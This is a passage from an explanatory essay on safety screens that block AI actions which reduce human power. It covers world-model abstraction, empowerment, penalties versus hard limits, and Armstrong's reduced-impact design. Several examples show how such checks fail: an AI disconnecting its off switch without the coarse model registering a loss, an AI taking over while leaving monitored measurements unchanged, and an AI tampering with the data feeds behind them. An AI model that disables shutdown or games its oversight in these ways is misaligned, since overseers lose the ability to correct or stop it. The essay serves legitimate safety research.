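# Coarse-grained world models for screening out actions that reduce human power

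## Basic ideas of screening actions with a simplified model

Screening for losses of human power is a proposed safety step for AI systems that plan ahead. Before choosing an action, the system predicts how each available action would change people's ability to shape what happens, and removes any that would reduce this ability by more than a set amount. It then picks the remaining action that best serves its task. The proposal responds to a common worry in AI safety research that AI systems could take control away from people, suddenly or gradually, without anyone intending it. Part of its appeal is that the system only has to work out what people could still get, without finding out what they want.

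Predicting whether an action will reduce human power requires a model of the world, and a model of anything as large as a society leaves most of it out. An action can therefore look harmless in the model because the model omits whatever makes it harmful.

### World models and cells

A world model describes the possible states of the world and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) uses the standard version, the Markov decision process. This process adds a numerical reward for each step and assumes that the current state and the chosen action are enough to determine the probability of each next state.

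*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that manages one manager's calendar and keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to work together. In a model of this office, each state lists who has which room in which hour. The assistant can reserve a room, release one, or do nothing. The transition probabilities describe what the assistant does not control. For example, if it takes the large room on Tuesday, the team might move its meeting to Wednesday with probability 0.7 and cancel it with probability 0.3.

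Even this is a big model. Five rooms and a forty-hour week give 200 slots, and if each is simply free or taken, there are 2<sup>200</sup> states, roughly 10<sup>60</sup>, before the model includes anything about the people. The textbook planning method, value iteration, goes through every state on every pass, so it fails long before the model reaches the size of a town. Faster computers would not entirely remove the difficulty, because a model of society is part of the society it describes. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have designed a measure of human power for AI systems to plan with. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they point out that a world model that guides decisions will sometimes have to make predictions that change what they predict.

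The modeller simplifies with an abstraction, a rule that assigns each detailed state to a coarser one. Abel writes this rule as a function φ from the set of detailed states to a smaller set. The detailed states that φ maps to the same coarse state form a cell, and the model does not distinguish between them.

Abel's example is a hallway *N* squares wide and *M* squares long, with the exit at the far end. Someone who only wants to get out can ignore how far left or right they are standing, so the *N* × *M* squares can be reduced to *M* cells, one for each row, without losing anything useful. But if there is a side door in the wall, the simplified model can't show whether the person can reach it in one step, because it no longer records their left-right position. The research on abstraction that Abel builds on and extends is mostly about whether a simplified model still supports good behaviour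 for a given reward. An abstraction can pass that test and still merge states in which people have very different amounts of power.

The rule for merging states does not determine how the coarse model behaves, either. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example in which two states fall into one cell, but one leads to state 3 and the other to state 4, so the cell alone does not determine which comes next. The designer has to choose how much weight each hidden state gets, and different weights produce different coarse models from the same abstraction. Abel's definition takes a weighted average, which can hide a rare but dangerous state, so some methods judge a cell by its worst state instead.

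### What an abstraction can drop

The most obvious things to leave out of a simplified model are features of the world. A model of the office might include only the number of free room-hours and leave out the fact that just one room has step-free access.

A simplified model can also skip time steps. Abel calls this action abstraction and gives the example of a hiker who thinks about getting from west of the bridge to east of it, rather than about each footstep. In the office, a model that moves a week at a time may show the same number of free hours on two consecutive Mondays but leave out the three days in between when only the manager could book anything.

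A simplified model can also hide differences between people. Yang and colleagues built a set of small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can clear or block paths by moving boxes. They trained the assistant only to increase the user's influence over later events. Depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds. If a model treats the user and bystander as one group, the user's gain could offset the bystander's loss and hide the harm. This matters because *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) suggests using coarse-grained states, actions and groups of humans to scale up its method.

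Finally, the model omits how people react. Colleagues who never get a room may start booking defensively, complain to the manager, or stop proposing meetings. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out such adaptation by having their simulated humans follow fixed rules. This is reasonable for showing that the problem exists, but it doesn't show much about how the problem develops. Heitzig and Potham worry most about this part of the model. In 2025 they warned that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly in the parameters for human behaviour, and so lead to a kind of wishful thinking. Their 2026 paper adds the choice of granularity as another possible cause.

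### The screen, step by step

Given a model and some way of measuring human power in it, the screen works as follows.

1. Predict what would follow from each available action, and what would follow from the baseline, which is usually the AI doing nothing.
2. Measure human power in each of these predicted futures.
3. Remove every action for which power under the baseline, minus power under the action, exceeds the tolerance.
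4. From the actions that remain, choose the one that does best at the task.

Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure this way, to limit a system that optimises something else, but they analyse systems that try to increase human power directly. Similar screens are more common for harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action leads to harm and can block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) withholds an answer when giving it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by a set amount compared with abstaining. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it does not.

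*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used toy worlds to show that a poor choice of baseline can make an agent behave badly. In one, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. An agent that must preserve the starting state has a reason to take the dish away, because eating the sushi is irreversible. A rule that human power must never fall below its starting level has a related defect. If people are losing power for reasons unrelated to the AI, every action may break the rule, including doing nothing. Heitzig and Potham note that their constraint could be impossible to satisfy.

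Comparing the actual world with one in which the AI had never acted solves the sushi problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase is broken in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to make a new comparison at each step, with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. They also project both worlds forward in time, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt won't break until later.

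A screen that branches at each step can miss losses that accumulate over many actions. If each action is allowed to reduce people's power by up to 1 per cent, a hundred successive actions that each reduce it by 0.9 per cent will all pass, leaving people with about 40 per cent of the power they started with. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore sets one threshold for each answer and another for the remaining risk over the whole deployment.

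### Why not subtract a penalty?

The obvious alternative to screening is to subtract a multiple of the lost human power from the reward and maximise the result. The invented figures below for the office assistant use a penalty of 2 points per unit of lost power and, for the screen, a tolerance of 1 unit.

| Action | Task gain | Power lost | Gain minus penalty | Passes the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
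| Reserve every large room | 10 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Reserve one large room | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The penalised system takes every large room, while the screened system takes one. If the penalty is raised to 3 points per unit, the penalised system no longer takes them all, because doing so scores 1 and the alternative scores 2.5. But it takes them all again if the gain from doing so rises from 10 to 12. A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas the screen rules out taking all the rooms however large the gain.

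Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for using limits instead of penalties in deep learning. A limit states a level that outsiders can check, whereas a penalty coefficient only sets how much one quantity counts against another, and lowering it can pass for routine tuning. They also show that sometimes no coefficient works. Suppose we want to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is *x* = arcsin ε, but no value of *c* gives this answer if we replace the condition with a penalty of *c* times sin *x*. The minimum is at π/2 when *c* is below 1, which breaks the condition, and at 0 when *c* is above 1, which satisfies the condition but makes cos *x* larger than necessary.

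Krakovna and colleagues instead favor penalties for side effects in general, so that a large reward can outweigh them. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid this however much anyone wanted the omelette. Ramirez and colleagues allow that penalties may suit soft preferences, so the disagreement is narrower. It is about whether a large enough reward can justify reducing human power, or whether human power should be protected by a safety limit. Those who propose a screen are betting that it should be a safety limit, and accept that a tolerance set too tight will rule out a lot of useful work.

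### What counts as human power

Human power here means how wide a range of outcomes people can bring about if they want to. Heitzig and Potham treat it as the capability to attain many possible goals, whatever a person's actual goals are.

That is different from welfare. Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen, whose point the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains with two equally undernourished people, one who is starving and one who is fasting but could eat. Asking people how they feel is not enough to find out what options they have, because those with few options often adjust to them and report that they are content. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI that serves its users' intentions can wear down their agency, and a forum post on the paper adds that people's real capacity to affect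 the world can shrink while they still feel that they have agency.

A loss of human power is also different from a gain in the AI's power. Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that showing that AI systems would gain power is not enough to show that people would lose it. He distinguishes between illegitimate power over people, the loss of their capacity to build decent lives, and humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. A screen might catch one of these and miss another, depending on what it measures.

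Change in general is also a poor proxy for loss of power. Many changes leave people's options as they were, and some losses of power barely alter which states the world can reach. According to Yang and colleagues, a state can stay reachable only because someone other than the bystander brings it about. Measures of reachability then show no loss, even though the bystander's own actions no longer make a difference.

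One widely used measure of human power is empowerment, which captures how much a person's actions can determine later states. Formally, it is the channel capacity from the person's actions to their later observations, which is the maximum information, in bits, that their choice of action could transmit to those observations.

Empowerment measures potential influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes without having a bottle in mind. Yang and colleagues compare two agents in locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. They calculate how much information actions carry under the behaviour they simulate, rather than the maximum possible, so results described as empowerment are not always comparable. Salge and colleagues also warn that a poor world model can skew the value. This is the central difficulty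 for a screen, because it always compares power as calculated inside the model.

Counting options is not enough either. The encyclopedia notes that a tenth brand of washing powder means something rather different from a vote in a democratic election. An abstraction that records the number of options but not their purpose would treat the two alike.

### Two kinds of error

A false negative is an action that reduces human power but passes the screen. If the office model counts only free room-hours, the assistant can swap an ordinary room it has reserved for the only one with step-free access. The swap passes because the count stays the same, but a colleague who uses a wheelchair can no longer attend meetings. A false alarm is an action that the screen blocks even though it does not reduce human power. For example, the assistant wants to reserve a room that painters will be occupying anyway,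 and the screen blocks the reservation because the model does not include the painters.

Errors of both kinds depend on the threshold as well as the model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports a simple simulation in which guardrails reject actions whose estimated chance of killing the agent exceeds a threshold. One guardrail used the true probabilities, so it had no modelling error. Deaths were near zero when its threshold was low enough, but frequent when it was 0.1. Another guardrail estimated the danger from experience, and under its less cautious settings it usually underestimated the harm of actions that were about as likely to kill the agent as not.

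A false alarm usually loses the benefit of one action, which people can recover by correcting the model and trying again. After a false negative, they may not get a second attempt, because the loss may be irreversible or may take away their means of correcting it. That is a good reason to prefer false alarms, within limits. Abstaining can itself be risky, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges. For example, an assistant that allocates hospital beds cannot assume that doing nothing is safe. In such cases, the threshold needs separate analysis, and an acting system needs a cautious default.

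Even a few false negatives can be serious, because in the final step the system chooses the most profitable action that passed the screen, not a random one. If taking control away from people is profitable, a single wrongly passed action among ten thousand may be the one it chooses.

Suppose an action in the detailed world reduces people's power by more than the tolerance allows, relative to a stated baseline. Does the simplified model predict this loss? If not, which missing detail was responsible, and could a different choice of cells have kept it?

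## How merging states hides a loss of power, worked by hand

A heater with four settings shows how a simplified model can miss a real loss of power and show losses that did not happen. A person can set the heater to level 0 (off), 1, 2 or 3, and the setting always works. Power here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can secure, so each doubling of the options adds one bit. Four levels give 2 bits.

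Two better-known measures give the same figure in this case. Heitzig and Potham's measure equals log₂ *k* when a person is certain to be able to reach any one of *k* goals. Empowerment reduces to the same logarithm when actions have no random effects, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes.

The coarse model records only whether the heater is off (level 0) or on (any other level). It has two cells, so the person's power in this model is 1 bit.

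Suppose an AI could alter the dial in one of three ways. Action A locks out the two middle levels. Action B removes the off setting. Action C replaces the off setting with a new, hotter level 4. The baseline is doing nothing, and the screen has a tolerance of 0.5 bits.

| Action | Levels left | True power | True loss | Coarse power | Coarse loss | Correct decision | Coarse screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
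| Do nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| A | 0, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Remove | Pass |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1.585 | 0.415 | 0 | 1 | Pass | Remove |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Pass | Remove |

The coarse screen gets all three actions wrong. It passes A, which halves the person's options, because one "on" level and one "off" level remain. It flags B and C, though neither reduces the person's power.

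### Levels of power and changes in power

The coarse model never overestimates the person's power in this example, because merging outcomes can't increase their number. It underestimates that power by 1 bit if the AI does nothing, 0 after A, 1.585 after B and 2 after C.

A screen doesn't use levels of power, though. It uses the difference between two of them, and the unseen part can change as well:

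coarse loss = true loss − (unseen power under the baseline − unseen power under the action)

A destroys the whole bit that the model leaves out, so the coarse loss is 1 − (1 − 0) = 0. C removes the one choice the model represents and adds one it leaves out, so the coarse loss is 0 − (1 − 2) = 1. Underestimating power at every moment can therefore make the screen either underestimate or overestimate the loss between two moments.

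A stricter threshold doesn't rescue this screen. To be certain of catching every loss above 0.5 bits, it would have to assume that any action might destroy the whole unseen bit, and so pass only actions that raise coarse power by at least half a bit. But coarse power is already at its maximum, since there are only two cells. The screen would remove everything except doing nothing. (Heitzig and Potham's full measure also takes account of how reliably a person can get each outcome, and a loss of reliability can hide inside a cell in the same way.)

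The rule about levels also holds for empowerment when outcomes are partly random. Let *A* be a sequence of actions that the person chooses in advance, *S* the later state, and φ(*S*) the cell containing it. The cell depends only on the state, so it cannot carry more information about the actions than the state does. This is the data-processing inequality:

*I*(*A*; φ(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds for every way of choosing the actions, so it also holds for empowerment, which is the maximum over all of them. Without randomness, the two sides have the same maximum only if no cell contains two states that the person can reach.

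Csaky (2026), in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that the gap also has an upper limit, which is the largest uncertainty about the state that can remain once the cell is known. For the heater with its original dial, this limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and the actual gap is 1 bit. Another of Csaky's theorems is closer to what a screen needs. It shows that when an optimiser uses one measure as a substitute for another, the possible damage depends on how much the gap between them varies across the available options. A large gap that is the same for every option does no harm. In the heater example, the gap varies from 0 bits under A to 2 bits under C, a range as large as the person's entire power.

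The inequality applies only if the person chooses the actions in advance. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the morning sky is cloudy. In a record that leaves out the clouds, rain tends to follow umbrellas, so the mutual information between them is positive, as if the person had some control over the weather. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, meet a related problem when they trace information from people's goals through their actions to the results. The ordinary inequality no longer applies once people respond to what they see, so the paper uses directed information, which counts only what the actions add to a prediction of the next state when the earlier states are already known. This removes the umbrella effect only if the abstraction keeps the clouds in the record.

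### When the cause is hidden

The heater model is limited, but it correctly predicts whether the heater will be on or off. A coarse model that has to average over hidden states can fail more badly, and can also overestimate the level of power.

Suppose an AI has an off switch. Pressing the switch always stops the AI if the switch is connected and does nothing if it is disconnected. The coarse model records whether the AI is running and whether someone presses the switch, but not whether the switch is connected. In the logs used to build the model, the switch was connected in 99 of 100 states.

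If the model averages over the two hidden states with weights that match the logs, the probability that pressing the switch stops the AI is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

We use this probability as the measure of human control. The AI now considers disconnecting the switch. In the detailed world, control would fall from 1 to 0. In the coarse model, the AI is running before and after, so the cell is the same and control is 0.99 both times. The predicted loss is zero, and the action passes at any tolerance. The data-processing inequality does not prevent this error, because it compares a detailed process with a coarse description of that same process, and the averaged model is a different process with its own probabilities.

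Changing the weights doesn't help. If the connected state has weight *w*, the model predicts control of *w* both before and after. Judging the cell by its worst state, as some safety shields do, gives 0 both times. New data would help only slowly. People would have to press the disconnected switch another hundred times before the estimate fell to 99 in 200, and even then nothing in the model would link the decline to what the AI did.

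Memory can sometimes make up for a missing distinction between states. In the two-state example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the previous action determines where the merged state leads, so a model whose input includes one more past action predicts perfectly. The switch is harder to handle this way, because the model would have to store the fact of the disconnection for as long as it lasted and detect every way of causing it.

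Learned models seem especially prone to leaving out variables like this one. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls the mechanism policy confounding. A variable can be unnecessary for prediction as long as an agent keeps to its usual behaviour, because something else always varies with it. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives an example called Key2Door, in which an agent must fetch a key before going to a door. On its usual route, the agent always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, so a learner can drop "has the key" from its representation and go by location alone. The return from location 6 is +1 on that route, but if an experimenter places the agent there directly, the return is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent has the key.

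The same problem arises with an off switch that nobody has tampered with, as it does with the key. The switch is always connected in the training data, so nothing in training leads the learner to record the connection. The omission matters when the AI does something new, which is when a screen is most needed. A planner that searches widely for high-reward actions also tends to find the places where its model is wrong.

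### When merging is harmless

Merging states leaves human power intact if it meets two conditions, one about transitions and one about goals.

The transition condition covers joint actions, which consist of one action by the AI and one by each person. For any two states *s* and *t* in the same cell, any joint action *a* and any cell *C*, the total probability of moving into *C* must be the same:

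Σ<sub>*s′*∈*C*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s′*∈*C*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *t*, *a*)

The states may lead to different places inside *C*. Computer scientists call a grouping like this a bisimulation, and probability theorists call the corresponding property of Markov chains lumpability.

The goal condition is that people's goals don't distinguish between states in the same cell. If a goal is the set of states in which someone has what they want, every cell must lie entirely inside or entirely outside that set.

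To see why this is enough, suppose the person has no steps left. By the goal condition, *s* and *t* either both satisfy the goal or both fail it. With one step left, the chance of success is the sum, over all cells, of the probability of moving to a cell times the chance of success from there. The transition condition makes these probabilities equal for *s* and *t*, and the no-step case shows that the chance of success is the same from every state in a cell, so the two sums are equal. The same reasoning then works for two steps, three steps and so on. Each goal is therefore equally attainable from every state in the cell, and any measure of power based on attainability has one value for the whole cell.

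This argument assumes that everyone behaves the same way in *s* and *t*. People who always choose the best action lose nothing by behaving the same way in both. But Heitzig and Potham's measure relies on a model of how people actually behave, and real people may react to details that differ between states in the same cell, such as whether a button has a readable label. For the argument to apply to such a measure, the predicted behaviour must also depend only on the cell.

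The heater meets the transition condition because the example ends once the person has chosen a level, so the levels can't differ in what happens next. It breaks the goal condition because someone who wants a slightly warm room cares about the difference between level 1 and level 3. If the person cared only about whether the heater was on or off, the coarse figures would be right, because A would cause no loss of power, while B and C would each remove the only choice that mattered.

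The switch example meets the goal condition but breaks the transition condition. It meets the goal condition because the coarse model still distinguishes a running AI from a stopped one, and people may want either, while nobody has to care about the wire for its own sake. The transition condition fails because pressing the switch leads to "stopped" with probability 1 from one state in the cell and probability 0 from the other.

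The goal condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the world. For example, people want a clean room but don't care where each dust particle is. They also show that too much detail can mislead. In one of their examples, an AI can either give a person a board of seven toggles that serve no goal, or make four real goals attainable. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is 9 bits with the board and about 3.70 bits with the four goals attainable, even though the person with the board can't attain any goal. A model that merged all the toggle settings would give the board 0 bits and leave the other figure at 3.70, so in this case dropping detail corrects the ranking.

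However, the list of goals has to come from outside the coarse model. Heitzig and Potham worry that a separately chosen list could distort their measure, since some goals come in many more variations than others. As an alternative, they consider making every state in the model a possible goal. But if the states are already coarse, the model then meets the goal condition automatically, whatever people want. The heater model would give 1 bit even if people cared about level 1, and it would contain no record of that goal.

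### Why preserving reward does not preserve power

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges the main reward-based ways of merging states in a hierarchy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises this hierarchy. The table lists them from finest to coarsest.

| What states in a cell have in common | Is the best coarse plan also best in the detailed world? |
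|---|---|
| Rewards, and the probability of moving to each cell, for every action | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action | Not always |

The top row is bisimulation with the added requirement of equal rewards, and the bottom row groups states only by what the agent should do, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also describes. Lower rows usually allow more merging, because differences between states that don't affect the agent's own decisions matter less and less.

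Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world with two extra variables, Color and Counter, each of which the agent can step through *d* values from any location. An abstraction that keeps the best action and its value can drop both variables without reducing the agent's reward. Suppose people wanted to control these two settings. With *d* = 8 there are 64 combinations, or 6 bits of power. An AI could remove all 6 bits by jamming both settings, and the coarse model would not change.

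Even the top row isn't strict enough, because in a standard Markov decision process only the agent acts. People are part of the environment, and the transition probabilities reflect what they usually do. If nobody ever presses the off switch, a world where the switch is connected and a world where it is disconnected have the same transition probabilities and rewards for every action the AI takes. The finest abstraction in the hierarchy may therefore merge them. The transition condition has to cover joint actions by the AI and people, because people's power includes actions they could take but never have taken.

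Approximation bounds have the same limitation. Two detailed states are rarely identical, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, ask how much an agent can lose if a cell contains states that differ by up to ε. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ sets how much the agent values later rewards. If the states in each cell have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss is at most

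2ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.95, the most an agent can earn in total is 20. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 0.8, or 4 per cent of that maximum. The bound for states with similar rewards and transition probabilities is much looser:

2ε (1 + γ(|*S*| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

The bound grows with |*S*|, the number of detailed states. With a thousand states and the same γ, it is informative only when ε is below about 1.3 millionths, because for larger values it exceeds the maximum of 20.

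Both formulas limit the loss of reward, and human power appears in neither. With the unused off switch, ε is 0 and the AI loses no reward, even though people lose all their control. One could try to adapt the bounds by treating every human goal as a separate task, with a reward for reaching it. The formulas would then limit the error in each goal's attainability. But the states in a cell would have to be similar for all these tasks at once, which would bring the cells closer to bisimulation again. The looser bound also depends on |*S*|, so it would be useless for something like the office calendar, with its 10<sup>60</sup> states.

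### Ways of choosing the cells

Many modellers choose an abstraction to suit a task. *ExoPredicator* (2025) is a robot planning system that learns short Python programs that each detect one yes-or-no feature of the scene. Its stated principle is that "the right abstractions depend on downstream tasks". That makes sense for a robot that has to turn on a tap, but an abstraction chosen this way would record whether an off switch was connected only if the connection affected the task. It would affect the task if interruptions reduced the AI's reward, but then the AI could also gain by disconnecting the switch.

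An abstraction chosen for prediction may keep many details that a single task would not need, but it can still miss rare states, because predictive accuracy is normally an average and rare states count for little in it. In the switch example, whether the switch is connected determines whether people have any control, yet it carries only about 0.08 bits of information per logged state, the entropy of a 99-to-1 split. Limited data makes this worse, because one disconnected switch in a hundred states is weak evidence for a separate cell. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh choose between abstractions with statistical tests, trading the better fit of a finer model against the difficulty of estimating it from few examples.

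People can also choose the cells themselves. Jong and Stone list human prior knowledge and computation from a given model as the two traditional sources of abstractions. A designer who knows that the off switch matters can require the model to record whether it is connected, however rarely that changes. This takes little effort, and for familiar forms of control, such as switches, vetoes and votes, it is probably more dependable than waiting for a learner to discover them. But it covers only what the designer thinks of, and someone who has never needed step-free access may not think to include it in the office model.

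The remaining option is to choose cells that preserve power itself. Researchers who verify systems with several agents have been doing something close to this, using logics whose formulas state what a group can bring about whatever the others do. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) starts from a grouping of states, which may come from a domain expert. It then computes two sets of transitions between cells: "may" transitions, which include everything that could happen in the detailed model and possibly more, and "must" transitions, which include only what is guaranteed. If the abstract model gives an answer of true or false, that answer holds for every detailed state in the cell.

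In the off-switch example, this method would treat the claim that people can stop the AI as undefined, instead of averaging the two states to get 0.99. Pressing the switch stops the AI in the connected state but not in the disconnected one, so in the merged cell it may stop the AI but isn't guaranteed to. The undefined result doesn't settle whether the AI's action causes a loss, but it gives the modeller a reason to split the cell.

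*Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022), which applies its results to the ThreeBallot voting protocol, defines a version of bisimulation that preserves what a given group can achieve when its members must act the same way in any two states they can't tell apart. This restriction is useful for measuring human power. If stopping an AI requires a code that nobody knows, some sequence of digits would work, but people don't have a strategy for stopping it. The bisimulation is also specific to a group, so merging states in a way that preserves the power of an AI's users may still hide a loss of power for bystanders.

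These methods give the kind of guarantee a screen needs, but they start from the detailed model. The may and must transitions are computed from it, and Jong and Stone note that merging states with the same one-step behaviour requires the true model of the environment. Abel and colleagues similarly object that exact abstractions for reward often require solving the full problem first, which defeats the purpose of simplifying it. The requirement is, if anything, harder to meet for power, because the check has to include actions that people have never taken.

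The coarse model alone can't replace this check, because it can't distinguish a switch that fails at random once in a hundred presses from one that is disconnected in one state out of a hundred. Both give a figure of 0.99. To tell them apart, the modeller needs either detailed knowledge of the switch or an experiment on it. This is easy for one switch, whose detailed model has only a few states, but for a whole society the modeller would first have to know which parts to examine.

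## Armstrong's list of measurements and the dispute over it

In a 2012 forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that an AI could limit its effect on the world by checking its plans against an enormous list of measurements. The check uses a deliberately coarse model, though the post is about change of any kind, not human power in particular. Commenters argued at length about whether an AI could get around the check.

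The design has two AIs, a master and a disciple. The master's only action is to write the disciple's source code, and the disciple does the work. The code travels along a wire, where a random event X either lets it through (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0). The designers make erasure very unlikely because they want to use the disciple, but the small chance of it gives the master a definite baseline, the future in which the disciple never existed. The master predicts both futures, and the more they differ, the more it subtracts from its score.

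In Armstrong's example the disciple makes paperclips in an open factory, and the score rises with each paperclip up to a thousand, then stops rising. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the general objective as

*U* = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the penalty and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Since this is a penalty rather than a screen, *u* needs a cap to keep large gains from outweighing it.

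### From detailed worlds to cells

The obvious way to compare the two futures is to take every detailed world *w*, find how much its probability differs between them, and add up the differences:

Σ<sub>*w*</sub> |*P*(*w* | X = 1) − *P*(*w* | X = 0)|

This fails because the worlds with X = 1 contain a working disciple and the worlds with X = 0 don't, so hardly any detailed world is possible in both cases. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so if the two sets don't overlap, the total difference between them is 2, the maximum. The penalty is then the same whether the disciple makes ten paperclips or seizes the planet, so it can't affect which action the master chooses.

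Armstrong therefore groups worlds by a list of measurements. His examples include the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the amount of pesticide used on strawberries. Worlds with very similar results go into the same cell *W*, with or without a disciple in them, and the penalty compares cells:

Σ<sub>*W*</sub> |*P*(*W* | X = 1) − *P*(*W* | X = 0)|

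Armstrong and Levinstein also list the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and want millions or billions of such variables. Nobody has to measure them precisely, because they only define the cells and the AI estimates the probabilities. The list has to exclude variables too close to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption, which would reveal that it was on. A whole country's consumption is probably too noisy to reveal this. The number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the list, and around 270 yes-or-no measurements give more cells than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> particles in the observable universe.

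The master has to estimate the two probabilities separately before subtracting. Suppose it can predict that switching on the disciple will disturb the air enough to change next year's hurricanes, but not how. It might then estimate a 0.3 chance of a hurricane in Florida both with and without the disciple, so the difference is 0. If the master instead estimated the chance that Florida has a hurricane in exactly one of the two futures, and the weather in the two were independent, the answer would be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. With millions of measurements, at least one would almost certainly differ between the two futures, whatever the disciple did.

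The formula for combining the differences also matters, because it determines whether one odd reading is enough to raise the alarm. Armstrong insists in the comments that it should be, and mocks the guard who reports no intruder on any camera except camera 5, which happens to be broken. The sum over cells meets this requirement. If the disciple puts iron into the upper atmosphere in an amount that would never otherwise be there, the two futures no longer share any likely cell, and the total goes back up to 2 even if every other reading is normal.

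Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using the largest difference for any single cell instead, which is far weaker if taken literally. With a thousand independent yes-or-no measurements, each equally likely to come out either way, every cell has a probability of about 10<sup>−301</sup>. If the AI fixes one measurement for certain, half the cells double in probability and the other half drop to zero, so the largest difference is still only about 10<sup>−301</sup>. The sum of the differences would be 1, half its maximum. They also say that softer versions of their formula could work.

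### Taking over without moving the numbers

Armstrong admits that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing GDP and the other measurements. He thinks it is more plausible that the disciple would interfere with how the measurements reach the AI. He also concedes that the cells might group together worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds they would consider the same. In a screen, the first error would cause false negatives and the second would cause false alarms.

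Armstrong defends the list by arguing that, if it is long and varied, a takeover isn't worth the risk. To avoid a penalty, the takeover would have to leave every measurement undisturbed at once, which gets harder with each one added. The cap on the score also leaves little to gain. If a modest plan produces 999 paperclips on average, conquering the world can add only one more, so even a small risk of a penalty should deter the master. The designers don't have to guess how the AI would misbehave, provided that any large misbehaviour would disturb something on the list.

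One commenter replied with the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. The commenter guessed that a much cleverer opponent might have a 1 per cent chance of finding a loophole on each attempt, which would give it a 63 per cent chance of finding one in a hundred attempts. Armstrong answered that having no obvious flaw must still have some value, and that researchers could test the idea on toy problems.

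A long list of measurements probably gives less protection on its own than Armstrong hoped. If a billion readings reach the AI through the same few data feeds, an opponent who controls the feeds controls all the readings. Armstrong does ask for varied ways of estimating the quantities, and this variety probably matters more than the length of the list.

Finding a safe weight for the penalty is also hard. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight, μ, so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that a million reductions might change nothing and the next might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour.

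### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in a comment on Armstrong's post that a huge penalty function over the world looked like a recipe for something that "will exert lots and lots of power", which the penalty was meant to prevent. An AI that loses points whenever the coarse variables leave their expected course has a reason to keep them on it, and a powerful AI might do so by filling the world with nanotechnology.

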